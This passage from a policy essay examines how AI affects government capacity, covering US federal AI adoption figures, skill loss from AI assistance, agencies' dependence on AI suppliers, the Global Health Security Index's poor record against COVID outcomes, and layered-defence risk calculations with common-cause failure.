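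- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain has made some progress towards a shared assessment. Its AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

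It is less clear what each country would gain. Britain is offering others the institute's help with testing models, a much smaller inducement than the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade rules. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part, and they are the countries with the most to lose if the other cheats. Independent checks could reduce that risk, but the announcement doesn't specify who would have the right to inspect a laboratory or what would happen to a country that refused. G20 declarations are also not legally binding.

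Burnham's government wants an international agreement on AI before it introduces a dedicated British law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare companies from conflicting rules. But members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing verification 25 years after the talks on inspections collapsed. If the AI talks stall in the same way, Britain could wait a long time for both the agreement and the domestic law.

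## Government capacity: staff, expertise and dependence on AI

Treaties and domestic laws achieve little if a government lacks the staff, skills, information, money and legitimacy to carry them out. AI could increase or reduce each of these.

| Source of capacity | What AI could add | What AI could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Fewer people can handle the same routine reading and drafting | Managers may cut posts before they know whether the software can do the work |
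| Skills | New staff can get a specialist's explanation at any hour | Experienced staff get less practice, and juniors may never learn to work unaided |
| Information | Officials can search records that nobody had time to read | Officials may accept confident errors |
| Money | Each case costs less, and tax evasion is easier to spot | Suppliers can raise their fees once an agency has no alternative |
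| Legitimacy | The public gets faster, more consistent service | Officials may be unable to explain a decision to the person it affects |

A gain in one part of government capacity can be wasted if another part is missing. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field test in which a model identified fake companies and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The tax department still acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

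### How much the US government uses AI

US agencies must publish lists of their AI projects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 projects at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year and about five times the 710 reported in 2023. The projects cover office paperwork, benefits processing, medical care and law enforcement.

These totals are rough at best. Agencies report their own projects, and some listed ordinary statistical software, occasionally more than once. The Department of Defense is exempt, and the lists leave out the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025. Nearly 60% of the projects whose stage was reported were still pilots or not yet in use.

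Adoption is also uneven. Thirteen large agencies reported 76% of the projects, an average of 211 each, while the 11 small agencies on the list averaged about five. Some small agencies may have less use for AI, but Brookings suspects that many also lack the staff and money to experiment.

Expertise has not kept pace with the number of projects. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government has advertised since 2016, about 1,600 mentioned AI. The Biden administration began a hiring drive in late 2023, but many of the new specialists were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration cut the workforce in early 2025. Between then and April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

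Agencies make up for this with contractors. Contractors worked on 72% of the projects in full use whose origin is known, compared with about half of those still in development. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, which would show up first in newer projects, or that they may be able to build a prototype but not a system that thousands of people use.

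Safeguards are the weakest part of the record. In 2025, agencies classed 445 projects as "high-impact", meaning that the output is the principal basis for an important decision. Agencies are supposed to report how they tested these systems, how they monitor them and how people can appeal, but some of that information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use. An agency may have done a test without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell.

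### Adopting AI too slowly or too quickly

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than the companies it oversees. Private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. If the gap grows, officials could respond to AI-driven problems too late to do much about them, while companies and lobby groups with better tools gain political influence. An agency that avoids AI for years may also adopt it in a rush after a crisis, when it has little time for testing and no experienced staff.

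If AI improves at an accelerating rate, a government that stays a fixed time behind companies will fall further behind them in capability. Suppose the best tools double in usefulness every year and the government always gets them two years late. If the government's tools start at 1 unit of usefulness and the companies' at 4, the difference is 3 units. Two years later the tools are at 4 and 16, and the difference is 12, though the companies' tools are still four times as useful. An agency that mainly has to keep up with the volume of company filings might be no worse off than before, but one that has to understand a new kind of system could be in serious trouble.

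DOGE used AI hastily at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer there had quickly built an AI tool to find contracts the department could cancel. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued around 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. The engineer said that nobody should simply run his code and do what it recommended.

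Vaintrob also warns that companies supplying a government's AI could use that position to escape oversight or shape policy, and that officials without expertise of their own would struggle to judge the products. Vaintrob therefore recommends measures that would make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and fixing old data systems, and proposes preparing for failure, for example with teams of outside experts who could join the government in an emergency.

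Some of the expertise an agency needs can come from outside it. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026) compares how US regulators handled gene therapies and automated vehicles. The regulators built up their own knowledge and also used their resources to help people outside government understand the new technology. Regulators could do the same with AI, though they would still need to know enough to recognise bad advice.

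### Too much state or too little

Bullock, Hammond and Krier consider AI that can do any decision-making task at least as well as a person. They borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor". The state has to be strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society has to be strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor lies either a "despotic Leviathan", which dominates its citizens, or an "absent Leviathan", which can't govern them. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

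AI could push a country in either direction. Cheap monitoring can make strict rules intolerable, as Fresno found with its lawn-watering fines. In 2022 Tesla had to recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. If governments monitored people this closely, they could punish everyone for trivial offences and suppress dissent much more easily.

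Individuals and companies could also use AI to hide money, invent identities or do more than officials can follow. An agency that still relied on people to read documents would lose control of what it was supposed to regulate, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

Bullock and colleagues also see large benefits. US tax authorities often audit poor families who claim a wage subsidy, partly because those returns are simple enough for basic software to check. Better AI could take a family's circumstances into account and check the complicated returns of the rich.

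The corridor is a useful metaphor but hard to test, because almost any change in government could count as a move towards one side. A state can also be both overbearing and ineffective. It could run a scheme like Australia's Robodebt while failing to supervise its largest technology companies. It therefore makes more sense to ask whom a particular agency can now control and who can control it.

### What if governments no longer need their people?

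*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose control of their government without a coup or a rogue machine. Governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and obey the law without constant force. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Local officials and commanders decided not to use force against them, and the regime collapsed within weeks.

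If AI did most of the work, governments would depend much less on their citizens. Individual income and payroll taxes now provide more than four fifths of US federal revenue. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would lose less money if its citizens were badly educated or unemployed. Automated police and weapons would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and software could replace many of the officials who now object to unlawful plans or leak them.

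Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and often have less need to listen to their citizens. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the same danger from the side of the rich and powerful, who would have less reason to pay for public schools if they no longer needed educated workers. The leading AI companies could also put pressure on a country by denying it access to software it relied on. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

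The main reply is that people would notice and vote to stop it. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about how much oil generally harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found no long-run harm, while Michael Ross and others argue that oil has harmed democracy since governments took control of their oil in the 1970s.

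Kulveit and colleagues answer that each loss makes the next harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. California's voters did eventually break the railway's hold on their state, but both the railway and the state still needed their labour at the time. Pensioners, too, have working relatives, and their governments still have to respect election results.

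The argument is stronger on why people would lose bargaining power than on whether they would fail to respond in time. It also depends on AI replacing most human work, which has not happened. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A lasting fall in that share, or in the part of government revenue that comes from ordinary people's wages, would be an early sign that the process had begun. If Norway is a guide, countries would do better to strengthen courts, elections and the free press before government revenue shifts away from wages.

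### "Compared to what?"

Law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) think AI is already damaging institutions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, the press and the rule of law.

They argue, first, that AI erodes expertise. Staff who rely on its correct answers get less practice and pass on less of what they know to their successors, and somebody has to find and repair its mistakes. Second, they argue that AI short-circuits decisions. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may never learn which rule it applied, and nobody at the company has had to defend the rule or had a chance to question it. Software also can't show a whistleblower's courage, because it has no job to lose. Third, they argue that AI isolates people. Staff who take their questions to an agreeable chatbot instead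 of a colleague get less practice at handling disagreement, which institutions need in order to correct themselves.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, asks what they are comparing AI with. According to Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that they set it against institutions as they ought to work, not as they do. Many courts are slow, and many people with a good case can't afford a lawyer. For them, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. (Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped to draft his response.)

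Perlman's question exposes a weakness in Hartzog and Silbey's argument. Government offices hid their rules and ignored internal critics long before they had AI, and an agency can require its software to give reasons. Hartzog and Silbey also exaggerate the technology's limits when they say that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

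But a comparison with today's institutions can miss slow damage. An office that adopts AI may make fewer mistakes in its first year and still be worse off ten years later if its experienced staff have retired and nobody has learned to do their work. Paul Horwitz, reviewing the exchange for Jotwell, sees Perlman as weighing harms against benefits and Hartzog and Silbey as urging precaution against an irreversible loss. The case for precaution therefore depends heavily on whether people lose their skills and how hard it is to get them back.

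### Do people lose their skills?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* offers some of the best evidence, from three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Some could use GPT-5 while working through a series of problems. The researchers then took it away without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

| Trial | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without earlier AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
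|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test with GPT-5's help. For the second trial, they tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

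How people used the AI may matter. In the second trial, participants who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never used it. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

These results apply only in part to trained officials. The participants used AI for about 10 to 15 minutes, took the test immediately afterwards and earned the same regardless of their answers. Some may just have been annoyed at losing the AI. A chemical reviewer with 20 years' experience won't forget toxicology after 15 minutes of using AI, and has a professional reputation to protect. But the reviewer may use AI every day for years, and the trials didn't measure the effects of such prolonged use.

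Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the clinics had also become much busier, so tired doctors or different patients may explain some of the fall.

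Pilots have long worked with automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their handling of the controls was still mostly good, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. This pattern is worrying for regulators, because their work consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

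Experienced officials will probably lose some ability at tasks they stop doing, though nobody has measured how much. New recruits may be the bigger problem because they usually learn on routine cases, which an agency would hand to AI first, and they have no earlier skills to rely on.

### Could the agency manage without its supplier?

An agency can gauge how much it depends on AI by asking whether it could still do its essential work if its AI supplier failed, changed its terms or came under investigation. Governments have faced versions of all three problems with ordinary software.

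In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide, and the US Social Security Administration closed its local offices for the day. A longer failure would do lasting damage. Suppose an office receives 1,000 files a month and has 20 reviewers, who can each finish 50 a month with AI but only 25 without it. After three months without AI, the office has a backlog of 1,500 files. When AI is available again, the reviewers can only keep up with new files, so the backlog never shrinks. With two extra reviewers, the office could clear it in 15 months.

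The terms on which agencies use AI can change because of price or politics. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. An agency that reorganised its work around the offer would be in a weak position to negotiate when the year ended. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first US company to receive that label. According to Brookings, the two had fallen out over surveillance, the use of AI in warfare and alleged political bias. Such a dispute can force an office to replace a supplier even when its software works well.

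An agency's dependence on an AI company is hardest to manage when the agency has to investigate that company. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into US officials' email through Microsoft's systems and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Federal reviewers blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, but the government kept using Microsoft's email because replacing it would have been very difficult. State Department analysts had discovered the break-in using detailed records that Microsoft provided at the time only to customers who paid extra. AI adds a further problem, because investigators who used the suspect company's model to analyse their evidence might reveal to the company what they knew.

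Agencies could test their dependence on AI by having a team work without it for a week. Managers would compare the team's speed and mistakes with those of a normal week and with records from before the software arrived. Agencies could also try moving the work to another supplier, or to a model they run on their own computers, which might be less capable but which no company could withdraw.

Regular practice would make the drill easier to pass. If the office in the example did one file in ten by hand, it would need 22 reviewers instead of 20. Experienced reviewers would stay in practice, juniors would learn the work, and managers would have a steady check on the AI's results. An agency that translates leaflets may reasonably decide not to pay for the extra staff. An agency that issues flood warnings or assesses reactor designs should be able to keep working without AI, even if more slowly.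 If a drill shows that it can't, it should rebuild that ability before it automates anything else.

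## Measuring a country's capacity to handle catastrophes

A drill can show whether one office could work without its AI. It is much harder to tell whether AI has made a whole country better or worse at handling hazards, because that ability has to be measured first. The most ambitious attempts to measure it concern epidemics. Researchers have built preparedness indices, which score and rank countries by how ready they appear to be for an emergency, and COVID-19 allowed them to check the scores against results.

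### How the best-known index works

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19. Researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019, *Global Health Security Index*). Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law requires a prescription for antibiotics. The team combined the answers into 85 subindicators, then 34 indicators, then six categories scored from 0 to 100. A panel of experts decided how much each category should count.

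| Category | Weight | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 | 55.0 | 34.8 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 | 36.7 | 41.9 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 58.1 | 38.4 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 26.4 |
| International commitments | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 48.5 |
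| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 55.0 |
| **Overall** | | **83.5** | **77.9** | **54.0** | **40.2** |

The United States ranked first, the United Kingdom second, and New Zealand tied for 35th. The team's main finding was that no country was fully prepared.

The researchers used only public sources, such as laws, government websites and news reports. Anyone can check the scores, but a country gets no credit for a capacity it hasn't documented publicly. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that some countries got a "no" for laboratory tests they could probably perform. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, scores had a correlation of 0.78 with a United Nations measure of how well governments provide services and information online, compared with 0.44 for income per person. The index therefore partly measures how much a government publishes. The team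 invited all 195 countries to correct their results, and 16 replied.

WHO has two tools for assessing countries, both based on the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on health threats that cross borders. In one, governments rate themselves every year. In the other, the Joint External Evaluation, a government invites foreign experts to assess the country together with its own officials. WHO introduced these evaluations after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, and more than 100 countries have volunteered for one. Governments can rate themselves too generously, and the external evaluations cover only countries that request them.

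### Higher scores, more reported deaths

Six months into the pandemic, Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared these scores with reported deaths in the 50 days after each country's first COVID death. Countries with higher scores on the index or the external evaluation tended to have higher death rates, even after adjusting for age. Vietnam, which ranked 50th on the index, was among the most successful at containing the virus.

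Countries with higher index scores still tended to report higher death rates as of October 2020, with a correlation of 0.35, according to *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). *Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity* (2022) also linked higher scores to more reported cases and deaths. But each additional point on the index was associated with 0.57 more fully vaccinated people per 100, which may partly be because rich countries were able to buy the early doses.

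Reported deaths are a poor measure of how many people died, because a country has to test patients and record causes of death before it can report them. Researchers therefore often use excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what they would expect from earlier years.

| Per 100,000 people | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths | 300 | 400 |
| Reported COVID deaths | 290 | 60 |
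| Share reported | 97% | 15% |

Country B lost a third more people than country A, but its reported death rate is only about a fifth as high. If A's good laboratories also gave it a high preparedness score, a researcher using reported deaths would conclude that preparation raised the death rate.

Real differences in reporting are about as large. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that the high-income region reported 74.6% of its COVID deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported 8.8%. Among countries with similar incomes, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 10.6% more complete death reporting.

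### Correcting for missing deaths and age

Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID killed mostly older people and rich countries have more of them. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. For each country, they then calculated a ratio:

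ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σᵢ (US COVID death rate at age *i* × people of age *i*)

The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died at the same rates as Americans of the same age. If that number is 10,000 and the country had 15,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.5.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess death rates was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess death rates. After adjusting for income as well, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.37. A 20-point advantage would therefore correspond to a ratio about 0.84 lower, a large difference given the world average of 1.79.

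Even so, the score would be a weak guide to any particular country. If scores and ratios both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen countries did better about 63% of the time.

The result also depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. When Ledesma and colleagues used figures from WHO or *The Economist* instead of IHME's, the relationship disappeared. For countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Many of these countries record too few of their deaths for anyone to count the excess directly, so all three organisations fill the gaps with statistical models.

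Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on reported deaths. That is plausible, but IHME's model fills the gaps partly with a measure of health-care quality, so it may assign more deaths to countries with weak health systems whether or not more people died there. Several of the paper's authors also worked for organisations that produce the index, and two worked for the Gates Foundation, which helped fund it. The reanalysis gives good reason to reject the idea that preparation made countries worse off, but only weak evidence that it saved lives.

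Countries that scored better on "risk environment", one of the index's six categories, did have lower death ratios in all three sets of estimates, with a correlation of −0.59 in the IHME data. This category covers conditions such as effective government, poverty, roads and electricity, and the experts had given it the smallest weight.

### Capacity that nobody used

The United States had the world's highest score for detection, but testing was one of its first failures. Federal restrictions stopped its excellent laboratories from using their own COVID tests until 29 February 2020, as the GHS Index team later recounted. Officials had also not sufficiently replenished the national stockpile of protective equipment after the 2009 flu pandemic. A researcher reading public documents in 2019 could have established that the laboratories and the stockpile existed, but not that they would be of little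 use in the first weeks.

Baum and colleagues list this gap between having a capacity and using it among ten reasons for the index's failure. Others include political leadership, sick pay, inequality and geography. New Zealand's government communicated clearly and followed scientific advice. As an island country, it could also close its border, an advantage that the index's scoring did not include.

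Public trust did count towards the score, but only slightly. The United States got zero for public confidence in government, meaning that less than 25% of people expressed confidence, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The U.S. and COVID-19*. Confidence was one of five items in an indicator that made up 19% of the risk environment category, which in turn made up 12.8% of the total. If the five items counted equally, full marks for confidence would have been worth

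0.128 × 0.19 × ⅕ × 100 ≈ 0.5 points

The country with the least possible public confidence therefore lost about half a point out of 100.

Judging a country's capacity to handle a pandemic by its preparedness scores looks like a mistake. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021. The study adjusted infection rates for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as population density and the seasonal pattern of pneumonia, and the share of infected people who died for age, smoking and other health risks. It then tested whether either outcome was related to 12 preparedness measures, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions. The preparedness measures had no meaningful relationship with either outcome. Infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted the government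 and one another, and in countries with less corruption.

Bollyky and colleagues estimate that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, there might have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide. With Denmark's level of trust in other people, there might have been 40.3% fewer, with a range of 24.3% to 51.4%. Both estimates assume that trust itself caused the difference. This is partly plausible, since trusting populations in middle- and high-income countries were also more likely to get vaccinated. But competent governments may both earn more trust and prevent more infections, which could explain the link between the two. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

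*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* supports the finding within a single country, linking higher social trust to lower COVID mortality. Its trust surveys ran from 2002 to 2018, before the pandemic, so a bad response to COVID can't have caused the low trust they recorded. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found more mixed results. After adjusting for income, confidence in government was associated with fewer deaths, but trust in the government's health advice was not.

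That paper and Bollyky's both used IHME's estimates but reached different conclusions about preparedness. Bollyky and colleagues separated infections from the risk of dying once infected, and adjusted for many more differences between countries. When reasonable choices of method change the answer this much, a comparison of fewer than 200 countries in one pandemic can't settle how much preparation helped.

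### Is "not meant to predict" a good defence?

Supporters of the index often reply that it lists capacities and makes no forecast. Ledesma and colleagues write that its measures "were not intended to serve as a predictive model". NTI likewise said in 2020 that the United States' top rank did not mean the country was adequately prepared.

The index's ranking of the United States above New Zealand is defensible, because leadership and luck can outweigh good laboratories in any one country. The index also covers dangers that countries didn't face with COVID, such as deliberate attacks and antibiotic resistance.

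Saying that the index was never meant to predict outcomes is a poor answer to the finding that, on average, scores had no relationship with them. A list of a building's smoke alarms can't predict whether the building will catch fire. But if people in buildings with more alarms were just as likely to die in similar fires, the list would be a bad guide to what to buy. Cameron and colleagues wanted governments and donors to use the index to decide which gaps to fill, which makes sense only if filling them tends to save lives. They also wrote that having "an untested capacity is not enough", and by that standard a pandemic is the kind of test that should count. Supporters can't treat a favourable study as proof that preparation works and then dismiss unfavourable ones because the index wasn't meant to predict outcomes.

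### Newer indices

The 2021 edition had 171 questions, with new or revised ones on misinformation, financing and how quickly a country could expand testing, according to the GHS Index website. The United States still came first, with 75.9, down from 83.5. Because the questions had changed, the lower score does not show that American capacity declined.

In July 2026 the index's makers and African partners published a version for Africa, with 190 questions about each of 54 countries. The AHS Index (2026) gives averages for three years.

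| Average for Africa | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 21.6 | 21.9 | 31.1 |
| Detection and reporting | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.2 |
| Rapid response | 28.1 | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| Health system | 23.6 | 24.3 | 37.5 |
| International commitments | 44.4 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| Risk environment | 44.7 | 43.1 | 41.4 |
| **Overall** | **31.0** | **32.4** | **41.5** |

Fifty-two of the 54 countries raised their scores by at least a point, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026). But the risk environment, the category most closely related to COVID deaths, was the only one that got worse. Countries averaged 56.5 for developing vaccines and treatments but only 20.7 for getting them to people. This comparison helps separate having a capacity from using it, though it too relies on public documents.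 A deadly Ebola outbreak was under way in Central Africa when the index came out, so it may soon be possible to check the index against another real emergency.

No comparable index of readiness for AI emergencies is widely used. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index instead rates how well placed governments are to use AI in public services. The closest index for catastrophes in general is probably the European Commission's INFORM Risk Index, which covers natural hazards and conflict and includes a score for countries' lack of coping capacity. That score comes mostly from national statistics on matters such as governance, communications and health care, so it can't show how quickly a government acts in an emergency.

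### How to measure AI's effect

Indices built from documents could become misleading as governments adopt AI. Emergency planning makes up 15.7% of the rapid response category in the 2019 index, or about 3 of the 100 points overall. An official could use a language model to draft the missing plans in an afternoon, then publish them, and the score would rise even if nobody read them. Scores could also rise if the index's researchers, who spent more than 15,000 hours on the first edition, used AI to find documents they would previously have missed.

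A better measure would record what people did and how long it took. The 7-1-7 standard gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to start an effective response. Aaron Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 41 past outbreaks and other health threats in five countries and found that 11 met all three targets. Regulators could keep similar records for chemical spills, contaminated food or power grid failures to see whether improvements extend beyond disease.

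An agency judged only on its response times could score well by reacting to every rumour, so the measure also needs a count of false alarms and missed hazards. Officials could assess the public's part in containment by recording how many households followed an instruction to boil their water. That would come closer to measuring the trust that containment depends on than a survey question about confidence in government.

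Real emergencies differ too much for an easy comparison, and the worst ones are rare. Drills can fill the gap if staff don't know the date or the scenario in advance. To isolate AI's effect, organisers could choose at random which teams may use it. The number of drills needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual statistical standard, is roughly

*n* = 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

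Here *s* is the typical spread of response times and *d* is the difference that AI makes. If times vary by about four days and AI saves two days, each group needs 64 drills. If AI saves four days, each group needs 16. Few agencies could run the 128 drills needed for two groups of 64, but several countries could use the same scenarios and combine their results.

Such trials measure what AI does for one team. They would miss its wider effects on trust or on the number of submissions an agency receives, because those effects would be the same for both groups. Detecting them requires a baseline from before AI came into wide use. The 2019 and 2021 editions of the index predate ChatGPT, but they mostly record which documents existed. Agencies could reconstruct a better baseline from dated laboratory reports, emails and inspection files from past emergencies, as Bochner and colleagues did for outbreaks.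 They should do this before the files' retention periods end, and record when each office began using AI so that researchers can compare early and late adopters.

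## How the changes combine, and how far history remains a guide

Whether AI makes a whole society safer depends on how its effects on scientists, regulators, diplomats and the public combine, and nobody has data on that. Two simple calculations can still show which factors affect the answer. They use invented numbers and do not estimate any real risk.

### Risk factors and layers of defence

Public health researchers study risk factors such as smoking as well as individual diseases. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to existential catastrophes, which would permanently destroy humanity's potential. A risk factor raises the chance of catastrophe from many sources without being a catastrophe itself, and a security factor lowers it. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century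 at about one in six, and thought that ruling out such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk. AI could be both a risk factor and a security factor, for example if it helped doctors spot an outbreak sooner but made the public less willing to believe them.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide a society's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive to rebuild. The chance that a hazard causes extinction is then

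*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any one of them halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually favour spending on all three, because the cheap improvements in any layer run out.

The same multiplication works for smaller disasters. If each of the three layers fails independently in 10% of challenges, all three fail together in 0.1% of them. If AI then doubles the number of challenges, perhaps by helping more people design pathogens, halving one layer's failure rate returns the total risk to its original level. Halving all three rates cuts it to a quarter of that level.

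### When the layers fail together

In practice, safeguards often share a weakness, so one event or condition can make several fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. In 1977 a terrorist bomb closed an airport in the Canary Islands, and airlines diverted their flights to nearby Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so pilots had to taxi along the runway. The bomb had indirectly removed the usual separation between aircraft taxiing and taking off, and two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people.

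Now suppose that in 5% of challenges, a shared weakness makes each layer fail half the time. In the other 95%, each still fails 10% of the time.

One layer's average failure rate: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 12%

Chance that all three fail: 0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.72%

Each layer looks only slightly worse than before, but joint failure is about seven times as common. An analyst who measured the layers separately and multiplied the results would get 0.17%, less than a quarter of the true figure. The formula *p* = *c* × *g* × *e* still holds, but only if the analyst measures response and resilience on the hazards that reach them. In this example, response fails against 18% of the hazards that reach it and resilience against 33%, because hazards that get past prevention disproportionately exploit the shared weakness.

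AI could therefore improve every layer and still make the whole system worse. Suppose it halves each layer's ordinary failure rate from 10% to 5%, but all three layers now rely on the same model.

| | Without AI | AI, no shared weakness | AI, shared weakness in 5% of challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's average failure rate | 10% | 5% | 7.25% |
| All three layers fail | 0.1% | 0.0125% | 0.64% |

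In the last column, every agency could truthfully report that AI had reduced its failures, even though the chance of total failure had risen more than sixfold. AI would lower that chance only if the shared weakness affected fewer than about 0.7% of challenges.

Nobody knows how common such a weakness would be. It could be a false belief about a chemical that a journal reviewer, a regulator and a parent all pick up from the same model, or an outage during an emergency. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. It warns that when many applications rely on the same AI model, an attacker can exploit one flaw in all of them.

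Institutions shared weaknesses before AI too. A recession can cut every agency's budget at once, and experts who trained together may make the same mistake. AI would make this problem worse if its errors overlapped more than those of the people it assists or replaces. Researchers could test this by planting errors in documents, giving them to several models and several experts, and comparing how often the models miss the same errors with how often the experts do. If the models often missed the same errors, buying from different suppliers would help little, and agencies would need some checks that don't use AI.

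### How much an old record should count

History is the obvious source of realistic failure rates, but the record comes from institutions that AI may since have changed. Statisticians have a similar problem when they use an old clinical trial to help interpret a new one. One solution, the "power prior" that Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, gives the old data a weight between 0 and 1. *hdbayes* (2025), a paper on software for such analyses, explains that at weight 0 the analyst ignores the old data and keeps the starting estimate, and at weight 1 the old data count in full.

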